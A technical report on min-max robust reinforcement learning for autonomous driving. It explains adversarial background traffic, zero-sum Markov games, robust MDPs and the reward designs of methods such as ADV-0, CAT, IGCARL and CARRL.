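# Min-max robust reinforcement learning with adversarial traffic for autonomous driving

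## The driving task, rare dangers and the idea of training against an opponent

Min-max robust reinforcement learning trains a controller against an opponent in a shared simulation. The controller receives reward for doing a task well, and the opponent receives reward for making it fail. In autonomous driving, the controller drives a car called the ego vehicle. The rule that turns its observations into steering, braking and acceleration is the ego policy. All other road users are background agents. The opponent, called the adversary, controls one or more of them to lower the ego vehicle's reward.

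Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary traffic, so a driving policy that learns from it encounters few of them. The method therefore trains the policy against an opponent that can create them on demand. Whether these situations resemble the dangers on real roads is a separate, harder question.

### Driving as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, using a score to judge the results. The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition dynamics, a reward and a discount factor. For example, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduced the ADV-0 training method, models driving this way.

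The state describes the scene at one instant. In these experiments the ego receives its own speed, steering and heading, the distance and direction to points along its route, and readings from a simulated laser scanner with 30 beams and a range of 50 metres. Ten times a second it responds with an action, which sets the steering, throttle and brake. The transition dynamics, written $\mathcal{P}$, give the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

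The whole method depends on the behaviour of the background agents being part of $\mathcal{P}$. If a driver who cuts in replaces a patient one, the ego faces different transition dynamics, although the road and the physics are the same. But when the other agents change their policies during training, the Markov assumption fails for a single learner, as Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field.

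The reward scores each step:

$$R_t=(d_t-d_{t-1})+0.1\,v_t+10\,[\text{arrival}]-10\,[\text{collision}]-10\,[\text{off road}]$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance covered along the route, $v_t$ is the speed, and each bracket equals 1 when its event happens and 0 otherwise. With distance in metres, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for ten metres of progress, or one second of driving at 36 km/h. A collision also ends the episode, so a car that crashes early loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards, which is often a larger loss than the penalty. The formula has no term for comfort or blame, so the ego receives the same penalty whether it caused the crash or another driver forced it.

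The return is the discounted sum of these rewards over an episode, and ordinary training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. It is 0.99 in the ADV-0 experiments, so a reward 90 steps ahead, at the end of a nine-second scene, still carries about 40 per cent of its full weight.

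### Where the traffic comes from

To run this process, a simulator needs roads and other drivers, which researchers usually take from recordings. A common source is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. It holds more than 100,000 scenes from six US cities, each 20 seconds long, with the positions of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists recorded ten times a second. Most driving is a car going straight at a steady speed, so Ettinger and colleagues searched a far larger set of recordings for merges, unprotected turns, close passes and hard accelerations. The frequency of an event in the dataset is therefore a poor guide to its frequency on the road. The ADV-0 experiments use 500 of these scenes, chosen for their complex interactions, with 400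 for training and 100 for testing.

Those experiments use the simulator MetaDrive (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), which gives up photorealistic images for speed. It simulates realistic vehicle physics at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC, and it can import real maps and recorded traffic. The simulation is closed-loop, meaning the ego vehicle's actions change the states it meets next.

Background vehicles in such a simulator usually move in one of two ways. Under log replay, each vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the ego does. If the ego brakes earlier than the human driver in the recording did, the car behind may hit it. Rule-based vehicles react to the traffic around them. The best-known rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speed at which that gap is closing. Simulators add a further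 rule for changing lanes. Rule-based vehicles mostly drive safely, so the ego gets little practice with emergencies.

### Why ordinary training neglects rare events

Expected return is an average, so rare disasters barely affect it. Suppose an ego policy earns 50 in an ordinary episode and nothing when a car swerves into its lane, which happens once in 100,000 episodes. Learning to survive every swerve would raise the expected return by 0.0005, while learning to take bends a little faster, for an extra 0.1 per episode, would raise it 200 times as much. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) noted in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that the expected reward can stay high even with a large penalty on failure, because failures are so rare in the simulator.

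Even if the penalty is raised until the average reflects the danger, the policy still has very little to learn from. Deep reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises the expected return fastest. Nobody can compute this gradient exactly, so the algorithm estimates it from a batch of sampled experience. When only a tiny share of the samples contains information about danger, the many samples of normal driving mask it. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names this problem and gives a theorem about it.

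The theorem compares two estimates of the gradient. Let $Y$ be the contribution of one sample and $B$ the set of safety-critical samples. The ordinary estimate averages $Y$ over the whole batch. The filtered estimate does the same, but first sets $Y$ to zero for every sample outside $B$. If normal driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, which is roughly the situation of a policy that already copes well with normal traffic, both estimates are right on average. If, besides, the size of $Y^2$ is unrelated to whether a sample is dangerous, then

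$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{ordinary})\;\ge\;10^{\,r}\cdot\mathrm{Var}(\text{filtered}),\qquad r=-\log_{10}\Pr(B)$$

For events that make up one sample in a million, $r$ is 6, and the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance of the filtered one.

Liu and Feng conclude that the variance of the ordinary estimate grows exponentially with rarity. Their rarity $r$ is a logarithm, so "exponential in $r$" means inversely proportional to the probability of the event. More importantly, the theorem fixes only the ratio between this variance and that of the filtered estimate, so they add the condition that the filtered variance must not itself fall exponentially as events get rarer. This condition is doubtful, because rarer events leave more entries of the filtered estimate at zero, which reduces its variance unless the gradients on dangerous samples grow to compensate.

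The difficulty remains despite the objection, because the useful part of the gradient shrinks as danger becomes rarer, while the noise from normal driving stays the same. In a preprint of the same article, Liu and Feng (2022) also describe the problem as a low signal-to-noise ratio, which is the stronger version of the argument.

According to the preprint, a fleet of self-driving cars as safe as human drivers would cover about 100 million miles for each fatal crash. Learning from failures also gets harder as the policy improves, because it fails less often.

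Engineers often call this the long-tail problem because many kinds of driving event are each rare but together account for much of the risk. Liu and Feng think the term misses the main difficulty, which is less the shape of the distribution than the fact that these events are rare and that weather, roads and road users can vary in an enormous number of ways. With so many possibilities, waiting for a particular dangerous combination to occur by chance is hopeless.

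Their remedies include training on more data from rare events, whether collected or generated. The preprint calls for near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient requires examples of both. One way to get such data is to run many simulated episodes and learn only from the worst few per cent, but Ma and colleagues note that this makes poor use of the samples. An adversary searches for dangerous events rather than waiting for them to occur by chance.

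### What an adversary can disturb

Researchers have designed adversaries that interfere with different parts of driving. Some alter what the ego vehicle observes, so that a pedestrian appears half a metre to the left of where she stands. Others alter the ego vehicle's actions, so that the policy commands five degrees of steering and the car turns by six. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) compare an agent and an adversary with the same controls to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. A third kind of adversary controls other traffic and can make another driver pull out, while the ego vehicle's sensors remain accurate and the car steers as commanded.

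Moos and colleagues sort the literature slightly differently, into attacks on observations, attacks on actions, attacks on the transition probabilities, and outside forces acting on the system. Hostile traffic counts as an attack on the transition probabilities, because the background agents' behavior is part of $\mathcal{P}$.

Each type of attack trains a different skill. A policy that has practised against faulty steering may hold its lane better, but it has learned nothing about giving way to a driver who ignores a red light. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), a study of controllers that must withstand outside forces, notes that confining the adversary to the agent's own action limits its influence by construction, but suits uncertain actions better than lasting disturbances of the dynamics. The ADV-0 paper leaves methods that perturb observations out of its comparisons because its own adversary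 works through the behaviour of other vehicles. This report focuses on that behaviour from here on.

### From control theory to traffic

Designing for the worst disturbance is older than deep learning. In the 1980s, control engineers developed H-infinity control, a way of building controllers that stay stable even when the model behind them is partly wrong. The engineers treat every modelling error as a disturbance. For instance, an aircraft that weighs more than its model behaves like the modelled aircraft with an extra force pushing it down. Let $w$ be the disturbance and $z$ the resulting error, such as the deviation from the intended course. The engineer looks for the controller that minimizes the largest possible ratio of the size of $z$ to the size of $w$.

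This problem has an equivalent form as a game between the control input $u$ and the disturbance:

$$V^*=\min_u\max_w\int_0^\infty\left(\lVert z\rVert^2-\kappa^2\lVert w\rVert^2\right)dt$$

The disturbance's objective rises with the error and includes a penalty proportional to the disturbance's squared size, weighted by the constant $\kappa$. Without this penalty, the strongest disturbance would always be the best one, and the controller would have to prepare for disturbances of unlimited strength.

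Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya applied the game to reinforcement learning. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000), they trained an "actor" that controls a pendulum together with a "disturber" that pushes it, and rewarded the actor more for withstanding larger disturbances. In a simplified linear version of the task, both learned policies came close to the exact solution known from theory. In the full task, the actor had to swing the pendulum up and balance it. Training used a weight of 1 kilogram, and testing used 3 kilograms and thirty times the friction. The robust controller could still swing the pendulum up, while a controller from standard reinforcement learning failed.

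However, the standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum, which both controllers had trained on, so robustness made performance worse there. The paper also notes that no solution exists when $\kappa$ is too small. The disturbance is then penalized so lightly that no policy can succeed against it.

Seventeen years later, Pinto and colleagues scaled the idea up, using neural networks for both the agent and the adversary. The adversary learned to push simulated walking robots at chosen points such as the feet. They called the method robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a name that is still used. The older line of work from control theory also continues. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) poses H-infinity control as a two-player game, solves it with deep reinforcement learning, and applies it to a quadrotor drone.

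Ma and colleagues were early to apply the 2017 method to driving. Their adversary disturbed the simulated car's own acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of the maximum, instead of controlling other vehicles. The car drove alone on a straight three-lane road, keeping or changing lanes.

A limit like that is easy to state for a push or a steering error, because a single number can cap its size. The path of a neighbouring car has no such obvious size. A three-metre lane change is harmless with fifty metres to spare but may be deadly with five, so a limit on hostile traffic has to account for the whole scene.

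## The max-min objective and the game it defines

Suppose a designer has settled on such a limit. Write Ψ for the feasible set, the adversary behaviours that respect it. Robust training looks for the ego policy whose return is highest when the traffic responds with the worst behaviour in Ψ. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* the objective reads

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_\psi)$$

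Here θ stands for the parameters of the ego's neural network and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce. The adversary's corresponding parameters are ψ. $J$ is still the expected return, but it now depends on the traffic as well as the ego policy.

For a fixed θ, the inner minimum over ψ is the policy's return in the traffic that is worst for it. The outer maximum compares policies only by this worst-case return, so driving very well in most other traffic does not improve a policy's ranking.

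A policy with a worst-case return of 30 is guaranteed to average at least 30 against every adversary in Ψ, and in ordinary traffic too if Ψ contains it. But the guarantee holds only for the true minimum, and training finds only an approximate one. If a weak adversary misses the worst attack, the estimated worst-case return is too high, and the policy can look robust when it isn't.

Many papers call this problem min-max because engineers who minimise a cost write it with the signs reversed, but the players' roles are the same. The game is zero-sum because the adversary's payoff is the negative of the ego's return, although designers can also give the background agents other goals.

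### How another driver changes the dynamics

No symbol in the objective stands for another car. The other cars are inside $\mathcal{P}_\psi$. Let $\mu_\psi(b\mid s)$ be the probability that the background agents take the joint action $b$ in state $s$, and let $F(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the physics of the simulator, which gives the next state once everybody has acted. Then

$$\mathcal{P}_\psi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \mu_\psi(b\mid s)\,F(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

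The natural dynamics $\mathcal{P}$ come from the same sum with ordinary drivers in place of $\mu_\psi$. Suppose a car is travelling just ahead in the next lane, and one ordinary driver in a hundred would cut in. Under $\mathcal{P}$, the car ends up in front of the ego with probability 1 per cent. An adversary that always cuts in raises this to 100 per cent, but it cannot make the car jump thirty metres, because $F$ stays the same.

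While ψ is fixed, the ego faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard learning algorithm can train it. The same holds for the adversary while θ is fixed, with the sign of the reward reversed.

### A game between two cars

An invented example with two cars shows how the objective affects a policy. The ego can keep its speed or brake early, and the other car can hold its lane or cut in. The table gives the ego's return.

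| | Other car holds its lane | Other car cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Ego keeps its speed | 10 | −20 |
| Ego brakes early | 2 | 4 |

Keeping speed works very well unless the other car cuts in, in which case it causes a crash. Braking early loses time whether or not the other car cuts in, and slightly more if it doesn't.

If 1 per cent of drivers cut in, keeping speed earns 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 on average, and braking earns 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.02. Ordinary training therefore produces an ego that keeps its speed. Braking is better only when more than a quarter of drivers cut in.

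When the other driver is an opponent, the result depends on who chooses first. Suppose the ego commits to an action and the other driver sees it before responding. If the ego keeps its speed, the other driver cuts in and the return is −20. If the ego brakes, the other driver holds its lane and the return is 2. The ego therefore brakes, and 2 is the max-min value in pure strategies, meaning single actions chosen without randomness.

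If the other driver has to commit first, the ego can get 10 if the driver holds its lane and 4 if it cuts in. The driver therefore cuts in, the ego brakes, and the min-max is 4, two points more than if the ego had to commit first.

No pair of pure strategies in this game is stable. If the ego keeps its speed, the other driver does better by cutting in, and the ego then does better by braking. Once the ego brakes, the other driver does better by holding its lane, and the ego then does better by keeping its speed again.

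Randomising closes the gap between 2 and 4. Let the ego keep its speed with probability $p$. Its expected return is

$$10p+2(1-p)=2+8p \quad\text{if the other car holds its lane,}$$
$$-20p+4(1-p)=4-24p \quad\text{if it cuts in.}$$

The first line rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet, at $p=1/16$, with a return of 2.5. The same calculation for the other player gives a cut-in probability of 1/4 and the same return. Either player could announce its strategy first without losing anything, as long as it announces only the probabilities and draws the action afterwards. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a common value of this kind.

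The two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a Stackelberg solution, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds knowing that commitment. The max-min objective is a Stackelberg problem with the ego as leader. In a finite zero-sum game where the players can randomise, both concepts give the ego the same strategy, and writers often treat them as one. If the players cannot randomise, the two can differ. The two-car game then has a Stackelberg solution, in which the ego brakes and earns 2, but no Nash equilibrium.

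### Why the worst case makes a policy cautious

The equilibrium ego brakes in fifteen of sixteen encounters, even on roads where 99 drivers in 100 would have held their lane. It averages 2.5 on those roads, because its mixture earns 2.5 whatever the other driver does, while the ordinary policy earns 9.7. Morimoto and Doya's robust pendulum controller also performed worse under normal conditions, needing extra swings on the unmodified pendulum.

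The max-min calculation does not use the 1 per cent frequency of cut-ins, so the answer would be the same if they happened once in a million encounters. Frequency can affect the answer only through the feasible set Ψ. If Ψ caps the probability of a cut-in at 10 per cent, keeping speed earns at least 7, and the robust ego always keeps its speed. Once the cap passes 25 per cent, the robust ego brakes almost always. A small change in the cap can therefore switch the ego from normal driving to very timid driving.

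Maximising average reward can also produce caution if the crash penalty is large enough. With a crash reward of −2,000 instead of −20, keeping speed averages −10.1 at a 1 per cent cut-in rate, so ordinary training should also teach the car to brake. In that case, the adversary mainly gives the car practice at handling cut-ins.

### Zero-sum Markov games

A drive is a chain of such encounters, and each choice affects the next. A zero-sum Markov game, also called a stochastic game, models this chain. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953. *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (Ren, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) defines one by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a,u)$ that depend on both actions, a reward $r(s,a,u)$ and a discount factor. One player receives the reward and the other receives its negative.

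Let $v^{\pi,\mu}(s)$ be the ego's expected return from state $s$ when it follows π and the adversary follows μ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$ with

$$v^{\pi,\mu^*}(s)\;\le\;v^{\pi^*,\mu^*}(s)\;\le\;v^{\pi^*,\mu}(s)$$

for every state and all alternative policies π and μ. The left half means that the ego cannot gain by deviating, and the right half that the adversary cannot push the return any lower. The equilibrium value satisfies a Bellman equation, a rule that defines the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

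$$v^*(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{u}\mu(u\mid s)\Big[r(s,a,u)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a,u)\,v^*(s')\Big]$$

Ren and colleagues have the protagonist minimise, so their version carries the opposite signs.

In the equation, every state has a table like the one for the two cars. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The −20 for a crash, for example, would combine the penalty with the loss of the rest of the drive. With few states and actions, every table can be solved exactly by linear programming. But steering and acceleration are continuous, so driving has no finite table. Ren and colleagues regard the search for the adversary's best action as the step that makes exact methods impractical.

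### Robust Markov decision processes

The same conflict can arise without a second player. An engineer may know only that the transition dynamics lie in a set $\mathfrak{P}$, and want the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. This problem is a robust Markov decision process. For hostile traffic, $\mathfrak{P}$ consists of all the dynamics $\mathcal{P}_\psi$ with ψ in Ψ. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), the link to stochastic games goes back to the first paper on robust Markov decision processes, by Satia and Lave in 1973.

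In the basic version, nature picks one member of $\mathfrak{P}$ before the start and keeps it. This makes the problem hard in general, and most of the theory assumes that $\mathfrak{P}$ is rectangular, meaning that it is a product over states, $\mathfrak{P}=\prod_s\mathfrak{P}_s$. Any permitted behaviour in one state can then be combined with any permitted behaviour in another. Nature in effect chooses afresh in each state, so a driver may be timid at one junction and reckless at the next.

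*The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) distinguishes two forms of rectangularity. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state. Under the stricter (s,a)-rectangularity, it chooses separately for each pair of state and ego action, which amounts to seeing the action first. In the two-car game, an opponent that sees the ego's action limits the ego to 2, even if the ego randomises. An opponent that chooses at the same time limits the ego to 2.5. At ten decisions a second, seeing the action first gives the opponent a tenth of a second's notice, which probably matters little in traffic.

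With an s-rectangular set, the worst case can go straight into the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathfrak{P}_s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. It is even simpler in the (s,a) form, where the ego picks the single best action and nature solves a small local problem for each action (*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, 2026).

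The right-hand side is a contraction, so applying it to any two guesses for $v$ multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Repeating the step from any starting guess therefore converges to the only solution. With γ at 0.99, about 460 repetitions reduce the error to a hundredth of its original size.

Grand-Clément proves that if the set is also closed, bounded and convex, max-min equals min-max, so the order of play makes no difference and a Nash equilibrium exists. The best ego policy then needs no memory, though it may have to randomise. Standard minimax theorems do not give this equality directly, because they require the return to be concave in the policy and convex in the dynamics, and it is not. One of his proofs applies such a theorem in each state separately, which works because both players can change their behaviour in one state without changing it in the others.

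A neural network's parameters affect its behaviour in every state at once, so the proof does not carry over to neural networks. ADV-0 writes its objective as max-min and names a Nash equilibrium as its goal, but no theorem guarantees that the two coincide for the networks it trains.

### When the same driver stays for the whole episode

A rectangular set cannot represent the habits of real drivers. Suppose the ego meets the same car twice in one episode, with the payoffs from the table and no discounting. The driver is either aggressive and cuts in both times, or courteous and stays in lane both times, and the ego does not know which.

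An ego vehicle with memory can brake at the first encounter, observe how the other driver behaves, and choose its action at the second encounter accordingly. Against a courteous driver, it earns 2 for braking and then 10 for keeping its speed, for a total of 12. Against an aggressive driver, it brakes both times and earns 4 each time, for a total of 8. Its guaranteed total is the lower of the two, 8.

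The robust Bellman equation gives only 5, or 2.5 per encounter, because it takes the worst case at each encounter separately. The ego therefore guards against a driver who holds back once and then cuts in, although the set contains no such driver. The policy is safe because its guarantee also covers the two real types, but it keeps braking in front of a driver who has just shown that he is courteous.

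Over longer episodes the loss can grow. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and nature fixes at the start which one leads to a reward. Without memory, the agent can do no better than guess at random every time. With γ at 0.99, his formulas give this agent a return of 24.9, compared with 49.3 for an agent that remembers the result of its first guess.

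In the ADV-0 experiments, the ego observes only the present moment, so it could not use such a memory anyway. For example, it cannot distinguish a car that cut in ten seconds ago from any other car.

Computation also becomes harder. For general sets that tie the states together, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Grand-Clément adapts a proof of this from Joel Goh and coauthors. In the proof, the agent starts in the only state with a reward, and the adversary chooses its route. To keep the agent away for as long as possible, the adversary would ideally send it through every other state exactly once before it returns. Deciding whether a network of states contains such a route is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

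One solution is to tie the states together only loosely. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies sets in which a limited number of shared factors determines the transitions in all states, and these sets still allow a workable Bellman equation. The other solution is to let the adversary change the dynamics at every step after seeing the state. Past transitions then don't help predict its next move, so a policy without memory is again optimal. Making the adversary stronger in this way simplifies the mathematics, which partly explains why rectangularity is so popular.

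### Adversaries that react and adversaries that commit

As the Markov game prescribes, a reactive adversary chooses each action after observing the current state, including the ego's position and speed. ADV-0 instead sets the hostile car's complete path before the ego moves. Its generator produces the path from the map and the initial traffic, and the car follows it whatever the ego does. CAT (Closed-loop Adversarial Training), a 2023 method that ADV-0 builds on and competes with, also sets paths in advance, picking them from a fixed traffic prior, a model of how recorded traffic tends to move.

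Such an adversary chooses its path between episodes using the ego's recent drives, so at that stage it moves second. Within the episode it has to move first, and the ego can observe the path as it unfolds. If the ego in the two-car game could recognise a committed cut-in early enough, the game's value would be 4 rather than 2.5.

Committing the adversary to a path in advance makes some attacks too easy to escape. Suppose the ego is 40 metres from a crossing and approaches at 10 metres per second. The adversary travels at the same speed on a fixed path that also reaches the crossing in four seconds. If the ego slows to 8 metres per second, it arrives a second later, when the adversary is already 10 metres past. A reactive adversary would have slowed down too. A policy trained only against committed paths may therefore learn to avoid attacks by changing its speed to upset their timing, which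 helps little against a driver who adjusts.

Committed paths also cannot test negotiation. At a merge, a human driver may edge forward to see whether the car behind will yield, or speed up to close a gap another car is aiming for. At a junction, two cars may each wait for the other. In these cases the danger comes from how other drivers respond to what the ego has just done, and a car on a committed path does not respond. For the same reason, it can cause crashes that a real driver would have prevented by braking, so the policy may learn to avoid situations that other drivers would normally resolve.

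Committed paths are a realistic model of some of the worst drivers, who do not react to the ego. ADV-0 and CAT can therefore represent well the danger from a driver who runs a red light while looking at a phone. A fully reactive adversary might instead respond to every move the ego makes in a way that no human would. A complete path is also easier to check for realism, because the traffic prior gives it a single probability.

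The convergence proof in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* assumes an adversary that reacts to the ego, but the experiments train the ego against one that commits to a path. In the proof's Bellman equation, the adversary chooses a new distribution over paths in every state, after the ego's action. A committed path instead resembles a hidden driver type that persists through the episode, which the rectangularity assumption in robust Markov decision processes excludes.

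## What the background agents are rewarded for

The max-min objective sets the adversary's reward to the negative of the ego's return. Researchers have also given background agents other rewards. Some agents earn reward only for crashes, some also earn a bonus for restraint, and some earn reward only for failures that a better driver could have avoided. Others are not hostile and only try to reach their own destinations.

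| Reward | Formula | Behaviour it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | $\Pr(\text{collision})$ | Drives into the ego's path and ignores other ways to make it fail |
| Zero-sum | $-J(\pi,\mathcal{P}_\psi)$ | Causes crashes, but also blocks the ego or forces it off the road |
| Mixed | $-J(\pi,\mathcal{P}_\psi)+B$, with $B$ a bonus for restraint | Attacks no harder than necessary |
| Regret | $\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mathcal{P}_\psi)-J(\pi,\mathcal{P}_\psi)$ | Creates situations that are hard but solvable |
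| Own driving goals | $J_i$, the return of background agent $i$ | Heads for its own destination and avoids crashes |

### Crashes or lost return

Suppose the ego has 60 metres left to drive. Ignoring the speed bonus and discounting, it would earn 70 under ADV-0's reward if undisturbed, −10 if the adversary crashes into it at once, 0 if the adversary stops across the road and holds it there, and 40 if the adversary crashes into it after 50 metres.

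An adversary rewarded only for collisions receives the same reward for the immediate crash and the late crash, and none for the blockade. A zero-sum adversary receives the most for the immediate crash, less for the blockade, and far less for the late crash.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues for the zero-sum reward on the grounds that an ego that meets only collision-seeking attacks may overfit to a few kinds of crash and remain prone to other failures, such as leaving the road. To compare the attacks, the researchers generated 32 candidate paths for a hostile car in each of 20 held-out scenes. They repeated this at four points during training for each of five random seeds, and simulated all 12,800 candidates against the ego at that stage of training. The table shows the outcomes of the paths that each selection rule picked.

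| How the path is selected | Ego's return | Crashes | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
| Highest collision score | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
| Lowest estimated return | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| Lowest simulated return | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

Selecting for collisions produced the most crashes but barely more failures of other kinds than random selection did. Compared with selecting for collisions, selecting for low return lowered the crash rate by six percentage points and raised the rate of other failures by thirteen. In one of ADV-0's examples, the hostile car pushes the ego away from the centre of its lane, and the ego avoids a crash but stops making progress.

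This test measures which attacks each rule finds, but training on more varied failures does not necessarily make the ego a better driver. The closest comparison of how well egos drive after training is between CAT, which picks paths likely to cause a collision, and a reduced version of ADV-0, which picks paths by return but never updates its path generator. Across five kinds of test traffic and six learning algorithms, egos trained with CAT crashed in 27.9 per cent of episodes, and those trained with the reduced ADV-0 crashed in 25.8 per cent. Results varied by about three points between random seeds, so the choice of reward made at most a small difference.

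### The case for general-sum games

Two recent studies instead reward the adversary only for collisions. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a driving reward also covers efficiency and comfort, so a zero-sum adversary may focus on slowing the car or making the ride rough. Their method, IGCARL, gives the adversary 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, use the same reward in their method, CARRL. Both methods use general-sum games, in which one player's gain need not equal the other's loss.

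Both adversaries falsify what the ego observes rather than control the traffic. The task is a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the other cars follow the simulator's ordinary driving rules. The ego receives its own speed and heading, along with the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. The adversary first chooses an acceleration to induce, such as pulling out when the ego should wait. A search then alters the readings slightly, within a fixed bound, until the ego's policy responds with roughly that acceleration. The results therefore concern faulty or manipulated sensors, and support crash-only rewards for hostile drivers only by analogy.

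With a bound of 0.05 on each reading, IGCARL completed 87.2 per cent of turns, compared with 68.2 per cent for DARRL, the strongest earlier method. At 0.03, the figures were 74.5 and 57.3 per cent. At 0.01, three of the six baselines did better than IGCARL's 96 per cent. The paper's headline improvement of at least 27.9 per cent is relative to DARRL's success rate and amounts to at most 19 percentage points.

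More importantly, Fan and colleagues describe DARRL's adversary as also aiming at collisions, so IGCARL's gain over DARRL cannot come from giving up the zero-sum reward. The gain more likely comes from planning attacks over many steps or from the two extra constraints that IGCARL places on the ego's learning.

The ego's reward in both studies makes the zero-sum alternative look worse than it has to. At each step the ego earns its speed as a fraction of the maximum, and it loses 1 for a collision. The crash penalty is therefore no larger than the reward for one step at full speed, although the ego also forfeits all later reward if the crash ends the drive. A zero-sum adversary can thus gain a lot by making the ego slow down. Raising the crash penalty would direct the adversary towards collisions too.

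When the adversary is rewarded only for crashes, the ego's results give an upper limit on its crash rate instead of a lower limit on its return. If the strongest collision-seeking adversary causes a crash in 5 per cent of episodes, no permitted adversary causes more, but another could still keep the ego's return low by holding it at a junction for the whole episode.

CARRL limits how often the adversary may act. Wei and colleagues argue that danger on real roads is concentrated in a few moments, and that constant interference makes the ego needlessly cautious. Their adversary may falsify the observations in at most five steps of an episode of up to 30, so it has to learn when to attack as well as how. Because attacks are rare in the training data, the method stores the attacked steps separately and draws half of every training batch from them.

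With a bound of 0.03, CARRL crashed in 3.7 per cent of episodes, while the best baseline crashed in 31.8 per cent. At 0.07 the rates were 38.7 and 61.3 per cent. But CARRL was also the slowest method, averaging 11.0 metres per second without any attack, while the baselines averaged 12.6 to 13.0. So some of the added safety may come from the caution that sparse attacks were meant to avoid.

Applied to traffic, the idea could produce a car that drives normally for most of the scene and then pulls out. The ego vehicle would have to handle such a car without treating every nearby car as a threat.

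### Hostility with a bonus for restraint

Ma and colleagues kept the zero-sum term and added a cooperative one. Their adversary disturbs the car's own controls on an empty road, so this study, too, provides only indirect evidence about hostile traffic. But it compares the two kinds of reward with everything else held equal.

The ego car starts in the middle lane at 10 metres per second, and the simulator picks a lane for it to drive in. An episode lasts up to ten seconds, or 200 steps. The ego car earns reward for speed and for staying near the centre of the chosen lane, with small deductions for strong steering and acceleration. It loses 5 points for leaving the road, which ends the episode and counts as a collision in the study. The adversary can change the acceleration by up to 0.6 metres per second squared and the steering by up to four degrees.

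The researchers trained a baseline policy without disturbances and four policies against an adversary, one for each combination of two algorithms and two rewards. The first algorithm is the robust adversarial reinforcement learning of Pinto and colleagues, in which each player trains in turn against the opponent's latest version. The second is neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of the opponent's past behaviour, which a second network learns from stored samples. The ego and the adversary have different roles here, despite the term "self-play".

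Under the zero-sum reward, the adversary receives $-r_{\text{ego}}$ at each step. Under the mixed reward, which Ma and colleagues call semi-competitive, it receives

$$r_{\text{adv}}=-r_{\text{ego}}+3\,[\,|\delta_{\text{acc}}|<\delta_{\text{acc}}^{\max}\,]+3\,[\,|\delta_{\text{steer}}|<\delta_{\text{steer}}^{\max}\,]$$

where δ is the disturbance and each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds. The bonus is generous, since a step of perfect driving earns the ego only 3.5. It is also crude, because a disturbance just below the limit earns as much as no disturbance at all. But the adversary draws its disturbances from a bell curve, so it can collect the bonus reliably only if most of the curve lies inside the limit.

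The bonus is meant to adjust the difficulty to the ego's skill. An unskilled ego fails under weak and strong disturbances alike, so the adversary gains little from a strong one and would lose the bonus. Once the ego can cope with weak disturbances, the adversary may get more reward by giving up the bonus and using stronger ones.

Each policy then drove 500 test episodes under several kinds of disturbance. In one test, a new adversary trained against the finished policy. The baseline started with a high reward and no collisions, but its performance deteriorated quickly as the adversary learned. The policy trained with fictitious self-play and the mixed reward never left the road and kept an average reward of about 400 per episode. It also had no collisions under random disturbances drawn from a Pareto distribution.

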